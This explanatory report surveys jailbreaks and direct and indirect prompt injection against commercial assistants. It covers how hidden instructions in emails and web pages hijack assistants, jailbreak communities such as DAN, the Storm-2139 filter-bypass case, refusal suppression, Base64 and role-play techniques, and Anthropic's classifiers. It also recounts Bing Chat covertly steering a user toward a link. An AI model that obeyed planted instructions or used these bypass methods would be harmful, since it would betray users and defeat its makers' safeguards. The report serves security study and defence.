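# Jailbreaks and Indirect Prompt Injection in ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Workspace

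## What is a jailbreak, and what is a direct or indirect prompt injection?

ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Workspace are assistants that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built around large language models, which are programs that continue text. The first such chatbots answered from what the model had learned in training. Today's assistants also search the web, read a user's mail and files, and take actions such as sending a message or adding a calendar entry.

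A jailbreak is a request worded to make the model produce something its maker's rules forbid. A direct prompt injection is text a user types to override the instructions of the developer who built the application around the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, a document or a web page, and the victim's assistant reads them while working for the victim.

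### How an assistant assembles its context

When a user sends a request, the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context begins with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, which set out the assistant's task, tone and limits and describe the tools available to it. The earlier turns of the conversation and the new request follow. If the request concerns a document or a recent event, the application searches mail, files or the web and adds the passages that match best, a step known as retrieval. The model may also call a tool, for example to open a web page. The application then appends the tool's output and runs the model again on the longer text. A single context can therefore contain text written by the developer, the user, the user's colleagues and any stranger who has emailed the user.

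The application cuts all of this into tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers, and joins them into one sequence. To keep the parts separate, developers insert role tags, which mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), these tags should establish a ranking in which system prompts take priority over user messages, and the model may use tool output as information but never as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence. The model has learnt in training to respond differently to text depending on the tags around it, and no separate mechanism stops an instruction that arrives from the wrong place.

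Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers learned to fix. If a program builds a database command by inserting a name that a visitor typed, the visitor can include a command in the name, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language used to write such commands. The fix is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wished for the same separation between instructions and data in language models. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that injections in the input still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the database fix was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply to the current architecture of language models.

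The missing boundary can cause trouble even without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that somebody built on the documentation of one of his software projects. When its builder asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. The chatbot's search ranked passages by similarity, so it always returned something, even when the match was poor. This time it returned a release note containing a sample prompt that told the model to play a witty gerbil. The application pasted the sample into the context, and the model followed it.

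To study how a model processes role tags internally, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model attributes to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct tags, the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning. It scored 83% when the researchers removed every tag, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, so the wording affected the score more than the tags did. This had consequences for security. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to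 70% where they measured the most.

Outsiders cannot run such probes on the closed models behind ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, so extending the result to them is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since modern models generally rely on role tags. A missing boundary also does not mean that every planted instruction succeeds. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page and asked an agent to summarise the page, most of the models they tested followed the command in 0 to 2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance mostly to models recognising familiar attacks. If they are right, resistance should be weaker against unfamiliar ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted by Willison).

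### How a model learns to refuse

A model's refusals also come from training, not from a list of banned subjects that it checks before answering. After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a model will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as one for a soup recipe. Developers then train it on sample requests with suitable answers, including refusals. In the next step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. This leaves the model with a strong tendency to refuse requests like those it met in training, but that tendency can fail when a request looks different. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 specifically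 to resist jailbreaks and that jailbreaks still worked on it. Companies therefore add other layers, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and extra rules in the system prompt. Those rules are only more text in the context, so a prompt injection can sometimes override them.

### The same office assistant, attacked in each way

Suppose a furniture company gives its staff an assistant that reads mail, searches shared files and drafts replies. The company that made the underlying model forbids it to reproduce the full lyrics of copyrighted songs. The developer of the office application has also instructed the assistant to deal only with company business.

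An employee, Ana, asks an assistant for the lyrics of a song for a colleague's leaving party, and it refuses. She rewrites her request as a scene from a play in which a character sings the whole song, and the assistant gives her the lyrics. This is a jailbreak because Ana wrote the text herself and used it to get round a rule set by the model's maker.

On another day, Ana asks for her horoscope. The model's maker allows horoscopes, but the developer's instruction rules them out, so the assistant declines. Ana then types a paragraph written like a developer's notice lifting the restriction, and the assistant gives her the horoscope. This is a direct prompt injection because she has overridden the developer's instruction without breaking the maker's content rules.

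Then a supplier emails a price list. At the bottom, in white type on a white background, the supplier has written an instruction for any AI system reading the message to describe the supplier's chairs as the most comfortable in Europe. When Ana asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the summary praises the chairs. This is an indirect prompt injection. Ana has typed nothing unusual and has no reason to suspect that the supplier influenced her summary.

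| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The user | The user | A third party who can get text in front of the assistant |
| Whose rule it breaks | The model maker's | The application developer's | The user's request, and usually the developer's instructions too |
| Who suffers harm | The maker's reputation; other people, if the output helps someone hurt them | The business that runs the application | The user, and anyone whose data the assistant can reach |
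| Who could notice | The user knows; the maker may see it in filters or logs | The user knows; the developer may see it in logs | The user, only if the answer or action looks odd; otherwise whoever monitors the assistant |

The last row shows why indirect injection is especially hard to deal with. Whoever types a jailbreak or direct injection knows about it, but an indirect injection may go unnoticed by everyone it affects, since the text can be invisible on the page and the answer can look normal. Some attacks fit more than one column, such as a prompt carried in a link, which the attacker writes but the victim's browser submits.

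Praise for a chair is a trivial result, but the supplier could have asked for anything that the assistant is able to do. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Ana might quite properly type the same sentence herself. Nothing in its wording makes it dangerous; everything depends on who wrote it, and that is the piece of information that a single sequence of tokens preserves badly. (How such an instruction gets from the inbox to an action takes several stages, each of which can fail.)

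### Where the terms come from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, a text to translate into French. The text contained an instruction to drop the task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt, saying that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again. The next day, Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, because in both cases a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. Willison has always said that he named the attack but did not invent it.

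A public demonstration followed within days. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president unless he supported remote work. These were all direct injections, and they harmed only the startup. The next day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that his amusement was turning to concern, because he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable way to beat this one.

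Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in a February 2023 paper. They remarked that everyone had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. They considered an attacker who instead places instructions in material the model is likely to retrieve. To test this, they built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools all returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. In one test, a planted email made the assistant read the address book and send the same instructions to other people, like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its notes, and the attack took control of it again in a later session.

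They also tested a real product, Microsoft's GPT-4 search chatbot Bing Chat, which was later renamed Copilot. In a sidebar of the Edge browser, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in the comments of web pages stored on their own machine, then opened the pages and chatted. Bing Chat followed the instructions. It gave false summaries of search results, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and avoided The New York Times as a source. In one session, the researchers played a journalist, and the planted text told the chatbot to persuade the user without arousing suspicion. The chatbot steered the conversation from the weather to the journalist's work and name, then urged them to open a link. The planted text had not specified these tactics.

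According to the paper, Bing Chat at the time ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but complied when the same kind of text came from a web page. Microsoft appeared to be filtering users' messages and the chatbot's answers, but not the material the chatbot read before answering.

The evidence had limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, because they found long interactive conversations hard to score. They never placed an injection on the public web, so they did not show that a live search would pick one up. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or to ChatGPT's plugins. Their attempts on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked much less well inside larger projects. But the attacks took little skill. Many worked at the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to illustrate this.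 They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft before publishing.

### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

Specialists still disagree about how to define jailbreaks and prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the most widely used list of security risks in language-model applications. Its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* states that "jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection" in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. An earlier version of the entry, *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. OWASP's classification influences people who buy and audit software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection ranked first for the third year running in the edition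 of the list that OWASP published in August 2026.

Willison (2024) objected that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. Jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training. Schulhoff (2024) reports in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he stopped regarding jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection after a public exchange involving Willison, Goodside and Greshake.

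Whether it makes more sense to group jailbreaks with prompt injections or to separate them depends on whether one is studying models or protecting an office. The two attacks can share a cause inside the model. Ye and colleagues trace some jailbreaks and agent hijacking to the same confusion about who is speaking, though they count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a more privileged role, which excludes many jailbreaks. The attacks can also be combined. Greshake and colleagues planted a jailbreak in a web page to make Bing Chat produce false summaries. But Willison's division seems more useful for someone running an assistant, because the remedies differ. Even OWASP recommends safeguards in system prompts and input handling against injection, and continual updates to the model's training against jailbreaks.

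The terminology matters most when a company buys protection. A detector trained on known jailbreaks will look for features such as role-play and forbidden subjects. It may well stop Ana's theatrical request for song lyrics but let through the email about the sales figures, which contains no forbidden subject and reads like ordinary office work. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, admits that vendors' pages often promise "prompt injection protection" without stating which attacks they mean. A buyer who sees a high detection rate needs to know whether the test used jailbreaks, direct injections or instructions planted in documents, because the rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the others.

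It also affects how seriously people take the problem. Willison found that some readers dismissed prompt injection because they disliked safety filters. But even someone who wants no content rules does not want a stranger's email to direct their assistant. His ranking of the dangers has held up less well. In 2024 he thought that the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and that injection was far more serious. According to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, which it considered narrow and minor.

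## How do jailbreak communities trade and refine prompts?

Ana, the employee who wanted song lyrics, invented her own jailbreak. Early ChatGPT users often didn't need to, because they could copy jailbreaks from public forums. Someone would post a prompt, others would try it and report back, and someone would rewrite it when it stopped working. These prompts were free, but a smaller, better hidden business has also sold access to AI services together with ways around their filters.

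### Counting a year of shared prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Their sources were Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums; Discord, a messaging service whose groups, or servers, people join by invitation; websites that collect prompts; and two public datasets. For the most part, the researchers let users decide what was a jailbreak, by going by the labels that people had put on their own posts. Grouped by kind of source, their figures are as follows:

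| Source | Prompts | Jailbreaks | What marked a prompt as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums | 1,055 | 425 | The poster's label, or any prompt in the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak |
| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 | The poster's tag |
| Three prompt-collection websites | 12,763 | 509 | A tag or the word "jailbreak" in the entry, or any prompt on the site Jailbreak Chat |
| Two public datasets | 216 | 2 | The researchers' own reading |

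As a check, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement), so people can recognise jailbreaks. The score does not directly measure how often the users' labels were right, and prompts counted as jailbreaks whether or not they worked.

Jailbreaks made up about 9% of the collection, but that figure mostly reflects the choice of sources. Two websites with prompts for every purpose supplied 84% of the total, while one of the three Reddit forums existed only for jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers through a public directory. They checked the 20 largest ChatGPT servers and kept the six with suitable channels, so they would have missed small or secretive groups.

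To find out which prompts were versions of one another, Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 in pairs. They used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They linked any two prompts whose similarity passed a threshold of 0.5, then ran the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 groups, which they call "communities". Each is a set of similar texts rather than a group of people, and a single person could contribute to several. Because the method compares spelling, it should be good at catching edited copies but would probably miss borrowed ideas written in new words.

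About nine in ten of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted a small group's prompts over 42 days. The larger groups reached seven sources and 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and rework the prompts that succeed, while the rest disappear. That is plausible, but a group with more prompts will nearly always involve more accounts and a longer period. In the researchers' tests, a sample of prompts from the small groups also worked almost as often as those from the large groups. Popularity must therefore depend on other things too, perhaps where a prompt first appears or how entertaining it is.

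Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The busiest posted 36 prompts in three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

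The researchers also report a move away from conversation-based forums. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's new jailbreaks, and sometimes all of them. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. But the autumn website figures come from only one site, where users upload and tag prompts, because the other two websites contributed no jailbreaks after June. On that site, Shen and colleagues noticed people packaging a jailbreak with a model so that visitors could use it without copying anything, while Reddit and Discord served more to advertise it.

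Shen and colleagues planned to update their collection twice a year, but a later count as broad as theirs is hard to find. Their figures describe 2023, when nearly 90% of the jailbreaks on the busiest website were for GPT-3.5, so they are an unreliable guide to where people share jailbreaks in 2026.

### The rise and fall of "Do Anything Now"

The earliest and most widespread group in the collection was DAN, short for "do anything now". The first example appeared on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts of all kinds. It told ChatGPT, repeatedly and at length, to play a character named DAN who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. The most typical version also set up a game in which the character lost points for refusing. Variants had reached other Reddit forums and Discord by 9 February.

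The website Jailbreak Chat listed 79 prompts between February and May 2023, when it stopped adding new ones, and let visitors vote on how well each one worked on ChatGPT. Comments on Reddit and Discord served much the same purpose, since they were mostly about whether a prompt worked. None of this was a controlled test, because people asked different questions on different days and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. One group of researchers took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and sorted them into ten patterns.

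Meanwhile, people were rewriting DAN. A second family, which Shen and colleagues call "Advanced", appeared on 8 February and combined several techniques, such as claiming that the user had switched on a special developer mode and demanding that the model make up an answer if it had none. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN family. Jailbreaks in general grew longer over the year and were longest in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. Writers seem to have been adding text to get past each new safeguard. However, the researchers found no clear relationship between a prompt's length and its success, so some of the additions may not have helped.

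New jailbreaks usually surfaced on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, members asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, in case somebody detected them.

OpenAI did not announce what it had changed in GPT-3.5, so Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on three dated versions of the model. The prompts worked about as well on the June 2023 version as on the March one. Most of them failed on the November version, which would not even add one and one if the request was placed inside a known jailbreak prompt. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which apparently reacted to the jailbreak prompt itself and not only to the question inside it.

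They then reworded the failed prompts, as users do after such a change. They translated the text into Chinese and back, asked ChatGPT to paraphrase it, or added random typos. Some prompts began to work again, usually in fewer than ten attempts. A safeguard that recognises particular wording can block a prompt overnight, but it does little to stop the same idea in new wording, which anyone can look for in an evening.

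The last DAN prompt in the collection dates from 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues think OpenAI's repeated fixes may have ended the DAN family, though the timing fits only loosely. Jailbreaks still worked on the June version, and most of them failed only on the version released on 6 November, almost four weeks after the last DAN prompt. OpenAI may have changed the public ChatGPT site before it changed the versions the researchers tested. People may also have moved on to newer families.

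### Who writes jailbreaks, and why

For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the most active people in public discussions, then asked each of them to suggest others.

The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and a person who kept inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no education beyond high school. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to talk.

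Most took part in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One participant described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Another asked for a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax, but settled for a scene in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged, which he found more entertaining. Others were worried, including one who hoped to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control. A few participants attacked models for a living, one hoped to be hired to do it, and one had reached 100,000 people with a ChatGPT parody.

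Jailbreakers learned mainly by watching each other. One participant estimated that the scene had about a dozen active people on Twitter, who picked up one another's ideas in group chats and varied them. Others found material on Reddit, Discord, Slack and even TikTok. Few kept proper records. They relied on screenshots, scattered notes and memory, and many thought they should be more organised, so the few people who collected examples in blog posts or public lists had considerable influence.

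Inie and colleagues report that model developers, who urgently needed people to find weaknesses in their products, also used these public collections. One participant on a company's own attack team had begun with a methodical academic framework. For the next systems, the team started over and built up a stock of tricks, as Twitter users had been doing for six months. A public jailbreak therefore helps both users and developers, because developers can train against the same prompts that users copy.

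Inie and colleagues drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. A strategy is a general approach to the model, and a technique is a specific thing to try. Their working labels for the interview material included fictional settings, distraction, urgency and ordinary human persuasion. The list describes how these people worked and doesn't measure how many methods succeed. Participants typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, knowing that the prompt might fail the next day. Techniques went out of date faster than strategies. One participant, who had heard that standard prompt injections failed against Anthropic's model, wondered whether the whole method had lasted only from early to late 2022, but it kept working long after that.

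All the participants denied wanting to do harm. Inie and colleagues concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview, and they deliberately studied people who share their work openly. The Discord members who asked each other to keep prompts off public platforms were very unlikely to take part, so the study is better evidence about enthusiasts than about people who want to use the forbidden output.

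People outside this circle can write jailbreaks too. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu and colleagues studied 92 people with varied expertise as they tried to do so. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, participants with no training in computing succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better. Some asked the forbidden question directly, some imitated prompts they had seen, and some had an AI system help them write one. Yu and colleagues then built a prototype that generates jailbreaks automatically. If such tools become common, people may have less reason to swap prompts.

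### Paying for access: the Storm-2139 case

Shen and colleagues mention earlier research that had found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public models. A lawsuit has since revealed more about one such business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139. Some members created software to bypass the safeguards on AI services. Others adapted the software and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. The users mostly made sexual images, many of celebrities who had not consented.

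Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. By 10 January 2025, a judge had authorised the company to seize a website it considered essential to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

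Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and a customer's software identifies itself to Azure with a secret code called an API key. Customers sometimes leave these keys in code they publish. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, though Microsoft does not know exactly how they obtained them all. It also alleges that the group's users had a program with a simple form for requesting pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. A relay server allegedly passed each request to Azure under a stolen key, so that it looked like a paying customer's, then saved a copy of the picture and returned it to the user.

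Azure's filters still apply to anyone using a stolen key. They check both the request and the result for prohibited content, and Azure also rewrites image requests to make them safer. According to the complaint, the group's program tried to prevent the rewriting and told users when Azure had rejected a request for breaking the content rules. Microsoft alleges that this allowed the group to work out how to get round the filters. If so, the program automated the trial and error that Reddit users carried out in the comments. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images.

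These are one side's allegations, and they concern images rather than chatbot conversations. They are also fairly weak evidence of a market for jailbreaks, because much of what the group offered was access that someone else had paid for. Microsoft lists three users who got into its systems but, as far as it could tell, made nothing that broke its rules. The size of the business is also uncertain. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers claiming that one relay server had more than 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame each other.

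The seizure alarmed the group. Members speculated about who the defendants were, and some published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, an online summary of its cases with entries up to June 2026, credits the court order with cutting off the group's income. The summary records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two unrelated cases, but no arrest or judgment in this one.

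### Reddit and X change their rules

r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks, had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, which reported that month that Reddit had banned it. Most members were probably readers. In the 2023 data, only 183 accounts had posted jailbreak prompts there, or 1.4% of the membership, although the researchers' method picked up only prompts in a standard format and so missed some.

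Visitors found a notice that the forum had broken Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. The notice did not explain what the members had done. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its agreements to supply data to AI companies, but PiunikaWeb reports this only as speculation. One person complained on X that the forum had received no warning.

PiunikaWeb reports that new terms for X, formerly Twitter, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, forbade jailbreaking, as well as prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. The same terms allowed X to train its chatbot, Grok, on users' prompts, so the ban presumably covers attacks on Grok. It is less clear from PiunikaWeb's account whether the ban also covers users who merely post a jailbreak for ChatGPT. That would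 matter to the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, many of whom had met and traded ideas on Twitter.

PiunikaWeb says the two decisions look like part of a coordinated effort by the major platforms. It adds, without giving examples, that the code-sharing site GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks. Two companies acting in the same month is weak evidence of coordination, especially since X was already rewriting its terms because of a dispute over the Twitter trademark.

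It is not clear where the forum's members went. PiunikaWeb says that they were filling Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms, but it cites no figures and names no groups. Discord would be a natural destination, since a third of the jailbreaks in the 2023 collection came from there. A move to invitation-only servers would make jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, and the family whose members kept it on Discord took months to spread. Developers and researchers, who had also been reading the public forums, would have to wait longer to see new prompts.

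## Why do jailbreak prompts work, and how well do chatbots resist them now?

People who traded jailbreaks found them by trial and error and seldom knew why they worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how companies train models to refuse. They used these weaknesses to design new attacks, which they tested on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

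### Two weaknesses in safety training

Companies train chatbots to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can bring them into conflict, a weakness that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. In one attack, they made a harmful request and told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions like that one. Once the answer has begun this way, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then refuse, so the model tends to answer the harmful request.

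GPT-4 answered 1 of 32 harmful requests when the researchers asked directly. It answered 7 with the cheerful opening and 2 when "Hello!" replaced that opening. A second attack banned words and phrases that usually appear in refusals. GPT-4 answered 8 of the 32 under those rules and none when the researchers reversed them. The numbers are small, but each pair of prompts differs in little except the feature being tested.

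The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with Base64, a standard way to write data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned Base64 from its training text, and it complied with about a third of the harmful requests when both the request and the answer were encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, was less vulnerable to this attack because it mostly failed to make sense of the encoded text.

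The researchers judged every answer by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model answered on the forbidden topic, whether or not the answer was accurate or useful. By this fairly generous standard, their best combination of simple attacks succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and the best one for Claude succeeded on 84%. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers then tried only the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

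Wei and colleagues argue that larger models would not solve either problem. Their argument about competing objectives starts from the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In words, training tries to maximise:

*reward for preferred answers − β × distance from the original model + γ × skill at predicting ordinary text*

β and γ set the weight of the last two terms, which keep the model fluent but also pull it back towards its behaviour before safety training. More data or computing power does not remove this trade-off. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse as models grow, since safety training has to cover each new ability. The researchers conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect; a filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, will miss a harmful request written in it.

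Their evidence is indirect, because they could not examine how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the second cause by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time, since the combination may fall outside what its safety training covered.

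### Role play, disguise and gradual escalation

Role play mostly exploits competing objectives. The long instructions in the DAN prompts appeal to the model's training to follow the user's instructions. Many of the prompts also told ChatGPT to label its answer as the character's, so answering in character was the natural way to continue. Ana's scene from a play, which got her the song lyrics, is a mild version. Presenting a harmful question as research or teaching is another, because it appeals to the model's training to be helpful.

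Disguising a request exploits mismatched generalisation. The user may put the request into a cipher or a less common language, replace sensitive words with synonyms, or split them into pieces for the model to join. These tricks work only if the model can understand the disguised request but has not learned to refuse it. If the disguise is too hard for the model to understand, the attack fails for that reason and not because of safety training.

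Gradual escalation is harder to attribute to a single cause. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, describes two versions. In one, the user spreads a harmful aim over several turns that each look innocent. In the other, each turn goes slightly further than the last, which gets past defences designed to detect a sudden harmful request. Wei and colleagues tested single prompts and left conversations of this kind as an open question, but both of their causes probably contribute. After a model has gone along with nine small steps, consistency with its earlier replies somewhat favours going along with the tenth, and safety training probably includes few long conversations that slowly become harmful.

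Many successful prompts mix the families, so Hong and colleagues give a single attack several labels. The distinction still helps explain why a fix may not last. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role play, and every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including one that worked on GPT-4 for three quarters of the requests. But Claude also refused a harmless question wrapped in the same role play, and the training did nothing to stop the other kinds of attack.

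### Why a prompt often works on more than one model

Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 had success rates of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows how little some prompts depended on the particular model. The earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. These findings predate OpenAI's November 2023 changes.

If the two causes are right, this is not surprising, because companies train their models on similar text, in similar stages, with similar safety examples. That leaves similar gaps, which a jailbreak in ordinary language can exploit in most chatbots. Attackers can therefore develop a prompt on a model they can run freely and then try it on a closed one. Hong and colleagues list the use of such substitute models among the standard techniques.

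However, a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. The role-play prompt that failed completely on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most elaborate combinations worked on GPT-4 and Claude but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow them. A jailbreak therefore transfers only if the second model can understand the prompt and hasn't been trained to resist it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, also found that attacks tuned to one model or family did not always work on a wider range of models.

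### What companies have added since 2023

Companies still train models to refuse, using new jailbreaks as examples. They also patch quickly when a prompt becomes popular, as OpenAI seems to have done in November 2023. Both methods work best against attacks the company has already seen.

Companies use bug bounties to learn of attacks sooner. They pay outsiders to report jailbreaks privately, which gives skilled people a reason not to post them on a forum.

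A company that notices repeated jailbreak attempts can also limit or close the user's account. This doesn't make any particular jailbreak fail, but most jailbreaks come from trial and error, which becomes slower and more expensive if users lose an account every few failures. Account enforcement is weaker when attackers use stolen keys, as Microsoft described in the Storm-2139 case, and it offers no protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at home.

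The largest change is the use of classifiers, separate models that check the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both. A classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so a jailbreak can't use a cheerful opening to set that goal against safety. It can still have gaps in its training and block people who have done nothing wrong.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built and tested such a system for Claude. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and leaves other content rules to the model's ordinary training.

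The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of what the classifiers should allow and block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is blocked. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then produces variations by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's message. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

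To test the system, Anthropic ran a bug bounty through the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten set questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400).

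A language model graded each answer against a list of key points from an unrestricted model's answer to the same question. An answer counted for payment if it scored at least half as well as the unrestricted one. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

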